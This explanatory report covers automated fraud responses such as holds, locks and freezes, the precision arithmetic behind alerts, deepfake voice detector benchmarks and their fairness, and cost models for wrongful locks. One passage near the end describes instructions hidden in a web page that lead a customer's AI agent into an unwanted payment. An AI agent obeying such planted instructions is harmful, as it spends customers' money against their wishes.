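# Automatic escalation and account locking after AI-detected threats: error costs, human review and appeal

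## What happens between an alert and a locked account

Banks, call centres, employers and online services use software to look for attacks on the accounts they manage, such as a login with a stolen password, a payment set up by a fraudster, or a phone call in a synthetic copy of a customer's voice. A detector scores each login, payment, call or account for how likely it is to be an attack. The organisation sets a threshold, the score above which a given response follows. An alert is a case that scores high enough for the system to react. Some organisations send every alert to an employee before anything happens to the customer. Others let the software act first. It may escalate the case, which means handing it to a person with more authority, information or time, for example by passing a call straight to a supervisor. It may also lock the account, which stops the owner from using it.

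The detection system produces a score, and a separate rule written by someone at the bank determines the response. For example, the rule could lock an account at a score of 80, or it could prompt a phone call instead. Public manuals for two commercial products, one for phone calls and one for card payments, are detailed enough to show this separation.

### A call in a possibly cloned voice

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered a call-centre tool named Voice ID until support ended on 20 May 2026. A customer enrolled by talking for 30 seconds, and the tool used that speech to compute a voiceprint, a mathematical description of the voice's rhythm, pitch, intonation and loudness. When someone later rang and claimed to be that customer, the tool could compare the caller's voice with the voiceprint and check for spoofing, meaning recorded or synthesised speech.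 Each check needed ten seconds of audio by default, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, so the call was already under way when a result arrived. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* lists the spoofing result as a whole number from 0 to 100.

The bank's call flow, a script that routes each call to its next step, then sorted the results as AWS's *Flow block in Connect Customer* describes. A risk score at or above the bank's threshold meant high risk, and a lower score meant low risk. If the tool could not analyse the voice, the result was "inconclusive". The bank chose where each result sent the call, such as to an ordinary agent or a fraud team.

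The voiceprint check had its own threshold (90 by default), and a caller could pass it and still be rated high risk. One would expect this result from a good voice clone, which is built to resemble the customer. A bank that had switched on only the voiceprint check received no spoofing score.

AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID now detects fraud risk from voice spoofing* (2022) explained that the tool would mark calls with suspected spoofing as high risk on the agent's screen, so that extra precautions could follow. One obvious precaution is a step-up check, an extra proof of identity that the organisation asks for only when a case looks risky. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* mentions combining voice with a PIN or a security question. According to AWS's *Enroll callers in Voice ID in the Contact Control Panel (CCP)*, the agent could also repeat the voiceprint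 check, which required another five to ten seconds of speech, and, with the right permission, rerun the fraud analysis.

Whoever set the threshold and the branches could change the outcome, as could the agent or the caller, who might know the PIN. Suppose the threshold is 70 and a genuine customer on a bad line scores 74. At one bank she answers an extra question and carries on, but she loses access to telephone banking at another that has tied the high-risk branch to a lock.

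### A payment that looks like fraud

Stripe processes card payments for online merchants, and its fraud detector, Radar, scores each payment from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or above counts as elevated risk by default, and 75 or above as high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments unless the merchant changes the settings. Blocking a payment doesn't lock an account or stop the buyer's card from working elsewhere.

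In Stripe's own examples, a payment that scores 92 never reaches the card network, and a person may never see it. One that scores 68 goes to the network, which approves it, and then enters a queue where the merchant's staff can examine it, if the merchant's plan includes that feature.

If Radar wrongly blocks a payment, the merchant can put the buyer on an allow list, which stops Radar from blocking later payments with that card or email address. This does not retry the refused payment, so the merchant loses the sale unless the buyer pays again. Merchants can also write rules that request 3D Secure, in which the card's issuer asks the buyer to confirm the purchase. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a separate control for fraudulent card payments, a blocking threshold that follows the merchant's chosen risk setting. The merchant can simulate the threshold's effect on past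 payments.

If an error prevents Stripe from producing a risk score, it marks the risk as unknown and lets the payment proceed. This is a design decision, just as setting a threshold is. Designers of a call flow also need to decide what happens when the result is inconclusive.

### Right and wrong alerts

The system can be right or wrong when it raises an alert and when it doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. In their standard names, "positive" means only that the system raised an alert.

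| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | True positive: the attacker runs into the response | False negative: the attack passes as legitimate |
| **Legitimate user or action** | False positive: an honest customer runs into the response | True negative: nothing happens, rightly |

When a system has more than one threshold, a result's label, such as true positive or false negative, depends on the threshold used. Under Stripe's defaults, a stolen-card payment that scores 68 is a true positive for the review queue but a false negative for the block, because the payment went through. A claim that a detector "catches 90% of fraud" is hard to interpret without knowing which response the 90% refers to.

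### The range of responses

The table runs only roughly from mildest to harshest, because a ten-minute lock does less damage than a hold that makes someone miss a house purchase. The last column covers only false positives. At the mild end, false negatives are the larger danger, since a log entry does not stop a thief.

| Response | How fast it acts | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the cost of a false positive |
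|---|---|---|---|
| Log only: record the score | At once | Nothing to undo | Almost nobody |
| Warn: show a message to the user or an employee | Seconds | Yes, the reader can dismiss it | The user, in worry and a little time |
| Step-up check | Seconds to minutes | Yes, the user passes it | The user, above all one who has lost the phone or forgotten the PIN |
| Hold: delay one action for a limited time while someone checks it | Starts at once, lasts hours or days | Yes, but the lost time is gone | The customer, with the firm paying part in some countries |
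| Escalation | As soon as a suitable person is free | Yes, that person can send the case back | The customer waits and the organisation pays for staff |
| Lock | At once | Yes, usually by the owner proving identity | The owner, until access returns |
| Freeze: a lock that proof of identity does not lift | At once | Only by the organisation or an authority | Mostly the owner, for days or months |
| Closure: end the customer relationship | At once or after notice | Seldom fully | The owner, who must find another provider |

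Log-only mode is mostly a way to try out a detector, and Microsoft runs new detectors in such a mode before release. Its security software can disable workplace accounts automatically, but a customer's security team can reverse these actions.

Holds have the clearest legal limits. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a UK bank may delay an outgoing transfer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. The delay may last only as long as the bank's enquiries require, and at most until the end of the fourth business day after receipt. The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them, unless another law forbids this.

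The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, says in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that an unusual payment is only a reason to look further, because honest customers make unusual payments all the time. This matters for any detector built to spot odd behaviour. Once the enquiries clear a payment, the bank has to send it rather than wait out the four days. The bank owes the customer any interest and charges that the delay directly causes, including a third party's late fee, even if it ends up refusing the payment. It does not owe for wider losses, such as an investment the customer missed.

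India's central bank has proposed a longer hold, but only on the disputed sum. Its draft rules would require banks to use AI to flag unusual transfers of 1,000 rupees or more and to leave the rest of the account usable, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026). The customer would have 20 days to show that the transfer was legitimate, and the bank would have 10 days to examine the reply. An honest customer who replies on the first day could still wait 10 days for the money.

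### Locks and freezes

People use "lock" and "freeze" loosely. An ordinary lock is one the owner can lift by proving who they are, with a passcode or a passport, as when the bank suspects that a stranger has taken over the account. A freeze is a lock that the owner cannot lift this way, often because the bank doubts the owner's own conduct or the origin of the money, which proof of identity does not resolve. Suspicion of the owner can also explain why banks don't tell customers about a hold, which customers complain about. The FCA tells banks not to notify a payer of a hold if their enquiries lead them to suspect that the payer is complicit.

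Freezes can stop card purchases, withdrawals, transfers and bill payments, while wages may still arrive in the account but be unavailable to the customer. CBS News' *What happens if your bank account is frozen by mistake?* lists false money-laundering flags and mix-ups between customers with similar names among the common causes of mistaken freezes, and gives a range of a day or two to several weeks for clearing one. Freezes can last longer. Place (2026), in *Frozen or stolen?*, reports on a business owner who says Bank of America has kept about $50,000 of his money frozen for 18 months.

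*Revolut leaves customers cut off from salary and start-up business account* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a customer of the app-based bank, named only as Ian, who sent his contract and payslip as soon as Revolut asked for them. On day 20 he still did not have his salary. Revolut had blamed a technical fault at one point and a security check at another. It released the money less than 24 hours after the newspaper passed on his correspondence. This began as a hold on one payment, but a hold with no end date has the same effect as freezing the money.

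Closure is harsher because even a cleared customer may not get the account back. The Irish Times' *Revolut leaves customers without cash and tells them to sling their hook* (2026) describes a couple whose cards failed when they tried to buy €30 of groceries. Revolut had begun a security check without telling them, and it then emailed them to say it would close their joint and personal accounts, without giving reasons. UK rules now require 90 days' notice and a specific written explanation, according to A&O Shearman's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). But Alexander & Co's *New Rules Aim to Curb Sudden Bank Account Closures* notes that the rules have exceptions and cover only contracts agreed from 28 April 2026, so a customer whom a bank suspects of financial crime may not get the full protection.

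These stories are good evidence of how a freeze feels and how long it can last, but not of how often detectors go wrong. Newspapers hear from the people with the worst experiences, and neither Irish Times article establishes that an AI detector set off the restrictions.

### Where a person comes in

A bank that promises "human review" may mean any of three things. An employee may approve the action before it takes effect, as when the call-centre agent reads the warning and decides what to ask. An employee may review the case soon afterwards, as the merchant's staff do with payments that have already gone through. Or someone may hear an appeal, which is a user's request that the organisation reconsider an adverse decision.

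UK data protection law treats significant decisions differently when software makes them alone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on such decisions in March 2026, and it lists an automatic freeze on a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), a person's involvement counts only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision, while that person can still change it. The person also needs the authority, the training and the relevant data. Designing the system or doing occasional spot checks does not count. If a bank's software sets credit limits and staff look at a case only when the customer objects, the ICO treats those decisions as fully automated.

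The draft uses a different term, "human intervention", for the review that a customer can demand after the decision. Under ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), that reviewer must also have the power to change the result. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three months for complex or repeated requests. The guidance is still a draft, and according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the statutory code, which will carry more weight, is not expected before 2027. The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, with its functions unchanged.

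Suppose software freezes an account at 2 a.m., an analyst checks the case at 9 a.m., and a trained officer hears the customer's appeal the following week. Either person could have reversed the freeze, but it was still automatic because nobody had agreed to it for the first seven hours. On the ICO's reading, the analyst's later review does not change that. A right of appeal also does not guarantee that a person will hear the appeal. Revolut closed a Dublin start-up's merchant account over "general fraud and chargeback risk" and rejected the founder's appeal, which included an invoice, in 33 minutes. The Irish Times does not report whether a person read the appeal.

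Organisations that leave the first step to software usually do so because a thief can empty an account faster than an analyst can open the file. A hold partly solves this problem. The software stops the payment automatically, and the money stays in the account while a person decides whether to send or refuse it.

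## Working out how often an alert is right

Letting software act before a person has looked is easier to defend if most of its alerts are right. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is easy to overestimate. Suppose a vendor offers a bank a voice detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of genuine callers. If attacks are rare, nearly all of its alerts will be false, though many people would take those figures to mean that an alert is almost certainly right.

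### The arithmetic of rare attacks

If 1 in 1,000 calls is an attack (a rate picked for illustration), 100,000 calls include 100 attacks and 99,900 genuine calls. The detector catches 95 of the attacks but also flags 2% of the genuine calls, which is 1,998. The bank gets 2,093 alerts, of which 95 are right, so the precision is 95 ÷ 2,093, or about 4.5%.

The same steps work for any detector. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of attacks that raise an alert) and f for the false positive rate (the share of genuine cases that raise one). True alerts then make up b × d of all cases and false alerts make up (1 − b) × f, so:

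precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The 2% in the vendor's offer is a share of genuine callers, so it is different from precision, which is the share of alerts that are right. There are 999 genuine callers for every attacker, and 2% of them is about 20 people per attacker.

The argument comes from intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit a system's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. In the 2000 version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he warned that the false alarm rate needed for decent precision may in some cases be too low to achieve. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that people in the field still had no clear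 idea of what counts as a low rate.

The formula gives an answer for the phone line. Each row below changes one thing about the original example.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Detector catches every attack | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
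| 1 call in 100 is an attack | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 1 call in 10,000 is an attack | 9 or 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

Cutting false positives would raise precision far more than catching the last five attacks, which would barely change it. To match the 99% precision that Microsoft reports for its automatic response to attacks on workplace accounts, this detector could produce only about one false alert in all 99,900 genuine calls.

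When an alert has a precision of 4.5%, the flagged caller is about 45 times as likely as the average caller to be an attacker, which may well justify an extra security question. If the bank locked every flagged account instead, it would lock out 21 honest customers for every attacker it stopped.

The base rate also depends on where the bank uses the detector. Attacks are presumably more common among calls to change a phone number or reset a password than among calls to ask about opening hours. If 1 in 100 of those riskier calls is an attack, the same detector has a precision of 32% on them. The bank won't know the rate exactly, because some attacks go unnoticed, so it should run the calculation with several plausible values.

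### The equal error rate

The formula needs a false positive rate, and research on voice detectors often doesn't give a usable one. Researchers usually sum up a detector in a single number, the equal error rate (EER).

Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer genuine callers but miss more attacks, and lowering it does the opposite. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. An EER of 5% means that the detector flags 5% of genuine speech and misses 5% of fakes at that threshold.

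This is a reasonable way to compare how well detectors separate real speech from fake, but it poorly predicts what will happen on a phone line. A bank would seldom want the two rates to be equal, since at 5% each the example would produce 4,995 false alerts and a precision below 2%. The researcher also finds the threshold using labels that show which test recordings are fake, while the bank has to fix its threshold before the calls come in.

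Vendors still advertise with the EER. Modulate (2026) reports an average EER of 1.1% for its detector across the 14 test sets of Speech DF Arena, a public leaderboard, and also subtracts this figure from 100% to present it as "detection accuracy". This average allows a different, ideal threshold for each test set.

In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (June 2026), Zhou and Wang measured how much damage the choice of threshold can do. They tested SSL-AASIST, a widely used research detector that its developers had trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. They left the model unchanged and used 31,662 test recordings from that collection to find the threshold at which the two error rates were equal. They then applied the same threshold to In-the-Wild, which contains real-world recordings of celebrities and other public figures, and to a sample from ASVspoof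 2021, which adds newer fakes and various kinds of audio compression.

| Test recordings | Genuine | Fake | EER | Genuine speech rejected at the 2019 threshold | Fakes accepted at the 2019 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 3,300 | 28,362 | 0.21% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 19,963 | 11,816 | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 1,149 | 29,443 | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

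At the threshold a user would have had, the detector rejected 78.7% of genuine speech, which is far worse than its EER of 11.2% suggests. It still gave most genuine recordings better scores than most fakes, but nearly all the scores had shifted towards "fake" while the threshold stayed the same. On the example phone line, these error rates would mean about 78,600 false alerts and a precision of 0.13%, only slightly better than the 0.10% base rate that the bank would match by picking callers at random.

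Zhou and Wang then tried seven ways of correcting the scores without knowing which recordings were fake. They proved that stretching or shifting all the scores by the same rule can't change the EER, because the recordings stay in the same order. But it can change which recordings fall on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. The most successful correction on In-the-Wild assumed that the best-scoring quarter of the recordings was genuine and the worst-scoring quarter fake, and recalibrated the detector on those guesses. This cut the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. On the ASVspoof 2021 sample, where 96% of the recordings are fake, the same method made the detector accept every fake.

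That correction works only if the mix of real and fake speech is fairly even. Most of a bank's calls are real, whereas most of ASVspoof 2021 is fake, so the bank's worst-scoring quarter would be almost all honest customers, and the method would treat them as examples of fake speech. None of the seven corrections reliably helped on both collections.

The audit covers one detector with old training data, so the 78.7% figure does not predict how a current commercial product would perform. Other detectors could fail the same way, though, because a threshold tuned on one kind of recording can be wrong for another. Zhou and Wang recommend that researchers also report both error rates at a threshold carried over from other data. A bank can set its threshold using its own calls from customers whose identity it has confirmed by other means. Even if the detector flags none of these calls, the bank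 needs about 3,000 of them to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%.

### What the newest detectors achieve

Podonos, a start-up that evaluates voice AI, runs a leaderboard of deepfake audio detectors, each of which has to use its normal threshold. The test has 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine, and Podonos keeps the answers private. According to its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, the vendors all advertised accuracy of around 99%, but each had chosen its own test set and threshold.

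The most detailed account of the October 2026 results is *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, by Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for Neural Defend, the vendor in first place. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, the leaderboard's own site, confirms the ranking and the accuracy of 99.93%. Podonos has commercial ties too, since Resemble AI, which led the first three releases, has used Podonos to evaluate one of its speech generators. Vendors now run their detectors themselves, submit the answers and see their score before deciding whether to publish it, so some weak results probably go unpublished.

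The last column below applies the precision formula to the published error rates, again with 1 attack in 1,000 calls.

| Detector | Accuracy | Genuine speech flagged | Fakes missed | Precision on the example line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 50% |
| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Corsound AI | 87.79% | 1.0% | 23.1% | 7% |
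| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Even the leader's alerts would be wrong half the time. Accuracy is also a poor guide to precision. Corsound AI is less accurate than Pindrop and misses almost a quarter of the fakes, but its alerts would be right more often because it flags genuine speech less often. Aurigin AI, another vendor, raised its accuracy from 96.75% in June to 98.21% in October, but its false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 2.4%. On the example line, its precision would have dropped from 6% to 4%. The leaderboard weighs both errors equally because half its clips are fake, a proportion that almost no phone line has.

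The leader's 50% precision is very uncertain because it rests on two or three errors in 2,262 genuine clips. That count would be compatible with a true false positive rate of 0.03%, which would give a precision of about 77%, or of 0.3%, which would give about 25%.

It's also unclear how well these results carry over to phone calls. The genuine clips are mostly of people reading aloud and come from well-known public collections that a developer may have used for training. Podonos has prepared versions of the test with telephone-quality sound but had published no results for them as of the October release. Selvarajan and colleagues report that their detector was at least 99.69% accurate under every telephone and compression condition of a different public test. That is encouraging, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors were on genuine speakers.

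A vendor's results can differ between tests. Resemble AI ranks first on another leaderboard, DFBench (2025), but flags 5.6% of genuine speech as fake there, compared with 0.7% and 2.5% for the two Resemble detectors on the Podonos list. The tests may have used different versions, so part of the gap could be real improvement.

Detection seems to be harder for ordinary conversation than for speech read aloud. In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) examined how a strong research detector performed on nine collections of genuine speech paired with more than 160 sets of fakes. Its errors rose sharply on speech from generators released in 2024, and it did worst on meetings, interviews and social media. They conclude that a detector should flag calls for a further check and shouldn't be the main control on decisions such as large payments. The best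 commercial detectors have improved a lot since, so the "won't" in the title may prove too strong, but the advice is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Many phones and headsets use AI to clean up background noise, and *AUDDT* (2025) found evidence that a detector can mistake genuine speech for fake after this kind of processing. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, expects every detector to label some genuine speech as fake. People make this mistake too, and in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) they judged genuine recordings less accurately than most kinds of fake.

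### Who gets the false alerts

A false positive rate of 2% is an average over all genuine callers. Suppose a tenth of callers have an accent that the detector handles badly, and it wrongly flags 10% of them and 1.1% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%, and the bank still sees 1,998 false alerts, but half of them fall on a tenth of the customers. For callers with that accent, fewer than 1 alert in 100 is right, compared with about 8 in 100 for the rest. Callers who are wrongly flagged because of their accent are also likely to set off the detector again the next time they ring.

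The best-known evidence of such gaps is *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024), which tested six research detectors, all trained on ASVspoof 2019. The test data were about 0.9 million genuine recordings by volunteers of different ages, accents and genders, and 21,855 clips of people who stutter. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the detectors flagged an average of 82% of the stuttering clips, ranging from 52% to 97% for individual detectors. Replacing the fluent genuine speech in a standard test with the stuttering clips raised the average EER from 5.3% to 36.3%.

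Stuttering probably explains only part of that gap. The stuttering clips came from podcasts, while the standard test's fluent speech was recorded cleanly, and the In-the-Wild result shows that a change in recording conditions alone can make a threshold stop working. One of the six detectors also flagged every recording by the fluent volunteers. A better test would compare people who stutter with fluent speakers recorded in the same way. Without that comparison, the 82% is a poor estimate of the effect of stuttering itself, though it is still reason for serious concern about old detectors.

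The accent comparisons are more convincing because all the groups came from the same collection, although their microphones may still have differed. One detector, of the same design as the one in the threshold audit, flagged women with South Asian accents more often than Canadian women, by 52 percentage points at one threshold and 9 at another. Its EER on the standard test was only 0.23%. Yadav and colleagues found that most of the detectors also made more mistakes with teenagers and people in their sixties, and flagged men more often than women, although some detectors flagged women more in certain age groups.

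Later work has looked mostly at gender. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) compares detectors on five measures of fairness because an EER doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups. *SCDF* (2025) provides recordings labelled with the speakers' characteristics, which fairness tests need and earlier collections lacked. Balancing the training data may not be enough to remove gaps between groups. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) cites research on video deepfakes in which gaps remained after balanced training. Adjusting the threshold after training might also help, but nobody had studied this for audio or video deepfakes, according to *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026).

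A caller's mood can also matter. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, tested seven detectors on speech in which the emotion changes partway through, for example from calm to angry. On one set of acted conversations, such changes raised the false positive rate for genuine speech by up to 24.4 percentage points. Two older detectors reacted strongly when the speaker became more agitated, which is a problem for banks because a customer who has just discovered a theft may well sound agitated. The 24.4-point figure deserves caution because most of the detectors already had an EER above 50% on those conversations, which is worse than guessing, and because the researchers work for Reality Defender, a company that sells detectors.

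A bank that wants to know how much its false positive rate differs between groups of customers has to count false positives separately for each group, at the threshold it uses. It needs thousands of genuine calls per group to measure rates near 0.1%, and customers may not want their bank to record their accent or disability.

### When the customer sends software

The calculations so far assume that every caller is either a customer or an attacker. AI agents that log in and carry out tasks for customers fit neither label well. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that 37% of AI "power users" already treat AI as their main tool for managing money.

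In October 2026 several large US banks moved to keep these agents out. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup do not allow outside agents to log in with a customer's password, and the broker Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to move clients' money. Wells Fargo's new terms, in effect from 24 November, instead let customers use an agent at their own risk and treat anything the agent does as authorised by the customer. All four still let customers share account data with approved services that can read it but can't make payments.

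An agent with the customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate audit trail, so National Law Review calls the agent and the customer indistinguishable to the bank's systems. This seems overstated, since Schwab reports blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week, and Gulf News reports that a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot such activity. But Schwab's count leaves out any agents that it did not recognise.

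It's hard to say whether a blocked agent is a true or a false positive. The customer gave it the password and may have wanted the payment it was trying to make, but the bank never approved this way of logging in. The same banking source cautioned that such access isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily, and Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through these agents. A bank that counts every blocked agent as a caught attack will report higher precision than one that counts them as legitimate customer activity, even if their detectors are identical.

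IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, citing the news site Axios, reports that some agents have also contacted bank call centres. Suppose that 300 of the 100,000 calls in the example come from customers' agents with synthetic voices, and that all 100 attackers use synthetic voices too. A detector that recognised synthetic speech perfectly would flag 400 calls, of which 100 would be attacks. Its precision would be 25%, and better recognition of synthetic speech could not raise it. King notes that voice cloning also provides synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, so the detector would flag every call these customers made with such a voice, even with no agent involved.

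A bank can also make the opposite mistake and allow a payment it should have stopped. A fraudster can hide instructions in something a customer's legitimate agent reads, such as a web page, and get the agent to make a payment the customer never wanted. Checking who is logging in wouldn't catch this. Meta, whose Muse assistant is one of the agents that banks are blocking, is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal when an agent is acting for a customer. That could help a bank tell agents from intruders, but it wouldn't show whether the customer wants a particular payment. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, argues that a human should stay involved whenever money leaves an account, which would mean checking the payment as well as the login.

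## Counting the cost of wrongful locks and missed attacks

To decide whether to act on an alert, and to compare possible responses, a bank needs to estimate the harm from each kind of error as well as the alert's precision. A needless security question wastes a minute, while a needless lock can leave someone without money for weeks.

### What a wrongful lock costs

Locking out an honest customer has a fixed cost, however short the lock is, mostly in staff time and the customer's time on the phone. A second cost grows with each day the customer goes without the account. There is also a small chance of severe harm, such as eviction or a lost job, which rises the longer the lock lasts. In symbols:

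cost = F + k × t + p × S

Here F is the fixed cost, k the cost per day, t the number of days the lock lasts, p the chance of severe harm from a lock of that length, and S the cost of that harm.

Suppose a British bank wrongly locks the accounts of two customers. Dana has £300 in her only account, which receives her wages and pays her rent. Lewis has £20,000 in savings and does his everyday banking elsewhere. Each lock has a fixed cost of £30, of which the bank bears £20. Dana also loses £15 a day to borrowing and late fees, and Lewis loses about £2 a day in interest he could have earned elsewhere at 4%. Severe harm would cost either of them £6,000. A two-week lock gives Dana a 3% chance of severe harm and Lewis a 0.1% chance, while a one-day lock gives neither of them any. These figures are invented, except for Lewis's daily loss, which is calculated from his balance and the 4% rate.

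| | Dana, 1 day | Dana, 14 days | Lewis, 1 day | Lewis, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | £30 | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Daily costs | £15 | £210 | £2 | £31 |
| Chance of severe harm × its cost | £0 | £180 | £0 | £6 |
| Total | £45 | £420 | £32 | £67 |

A two-week lock on Dana's account costs six times as much as one on Lewis's, although Lewis has almost 67 times as much money. Dana bears £400 of that cost herself, more than she had in the account. Doubling Lewis's balance would add only £31 to the cost of his lock, whereas clearing Dana after one day would save £375. Lewis's cost would rise sharply if he needed the money by a certain date, for example to buy a house, because he would then depend on the account as Dana does.

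The total for Dana is also an average of very unequal outcomes. Of 100 customers in her position, 97 would lose £220 each and three would lose £6,220 each. A bank that phoned a dozen of them to ask how the lock had affected them would probably miss all three customers with the larger loss.

The Telegraph Online's *Digital minefield* describes a real customer in a position similar to Dana's. Pampa Das, who carries passengers on a motorbike in Kolkata, lost the use of her only account over 10,900 rupees, a little over $100. She had received the money over more than a year from an online scheme that paid her to write reviews. She travelled to Secunderabad, where someone had filed the complaint against her, but came back with nothing resolved. A police complaint led to this freeze, and the article doesn't mention an AI detector, but the harm to the customer is the same. Losing access to a larger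 sum can matter just as much to a business. The man whose $50,000 Bank of America has kept frozen told Place that it almost ruined his firm.

Some cost models leave out time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system, uses an assumed cost of 50 reais plus 2% of the amount for wrongly refusing a payment. This formula is reasonable for one refused payment, which the customer can often make another way. Applied to a locked balance, it would give the same cost for an hour as for a month and assign a far higher cost to Lewis's lock than to Dana's.

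The fixed cost matters most when payments are tiny. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studies fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, on a system where the median payment is $0.007. A $1 human review would cost 143 times as much as that payment. Running the detector and the reviews would cost more than $130 to protect $18 of payments. The paper recommends having people review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than reviewing each payment. Once the median payment exceeds about $0.50, missed fraud becomes the larger cost and reviewing individual payments is affordable.

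### The Wells Fargo freezes

In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, penalised Wells Fargo for many practices, including account freezes. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), from at least 2011 to October 2016 an automated system flagged accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit, so that employees could review them. If the bank then believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts too. Customers went without their money for an average of at least two weeks, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balance.

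Wells Fargo agreed to pay over $160 million to more than one million affected customers. That is about $160 each, or roughly $11 a day for a two-week freeze. This might cover a few late fees, but only a small part of the loss for someone who had lost a home.

In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter". The order doesn't use that phrase and gives no false positive rate. The one million figure therefore includes all the customers whose accounts the bank froze, and some of the deposits were presumably fraudulent. The system sent its alerts to employees, so the software may not have acted alone.

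The CFPB's legal reasoning did not depend on how often the system was wrong. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The order applies this test in a single sentence, but its findings suggest the reasoning. Two weeks without money is a substantial injury, and a customer can hardly avoid a freeze that covers every account at the bank. Freezing everything did protect against fraud, but holding only the suspect deposit would often have given the same protection, so the benefit to weigh is the extra protection from freezing the rest. On this reasoning, a freeze can be unfair even when the bank had good grounds for suspicion.

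The order required Wells Fargo to hold the single deposit, or use another measure short of a full freeze, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still block all withdrawals where appropriate. It had already changed its practice, and it settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order ended in January 2025 (Wells Fargo, 2025). India's draft rules, which would also limit a hold to the disputed sum, could take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Makwana (2026) in the newspaper Gujarat Samachar.

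### What a missed attack costs

After a missed attack, some of the stolen money may come back, and the rest is gone. Recovery reduces the total loss. Reimbursement only moves it, because a bank that refunds a victim from its own funds is paying for money that the thief still has. The cost of a missed attack to everyone together is:

cost = amount × (1 − share recovered) + handling + other harm

Non-financial harm can be serious even for victims who get a full refund. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), cites a survey in which 49% of victims said they trusted other people less afterwards and 21% felt depressed or anxious. Only 15% reported no long-term effect.

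Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, shows how little money victims may recover. Pix carried about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025, and each became final within seconds. Victims can claim through an official recovery scheme, under which the receiving bank blocks whatever is left in the recipient's account. Zeimarani and colleagues report from central bank data that the scheme returned 8.96% of the value of accepted claims in 2025. Another 52.3% was unrecoverable because the account was empty, and 29.8% was the unpaid remainder of partly paid claims.

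Thieves can move money much faster than most victims report a theft. In a case from the central bank's training material, criminals used mule accounts, which are used to pass on stolen money, and forwarded payments two to four minutes after they arrived. They moved R$863,000 through four layers of accounts in under five hours. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed in their simulator, based on complaint statistics, that about a third of victims report quickly, with a median delay of 20 minutes, and that the rest take a median of five days. Even the quick reports would usually come too late to catch the money in the first account.

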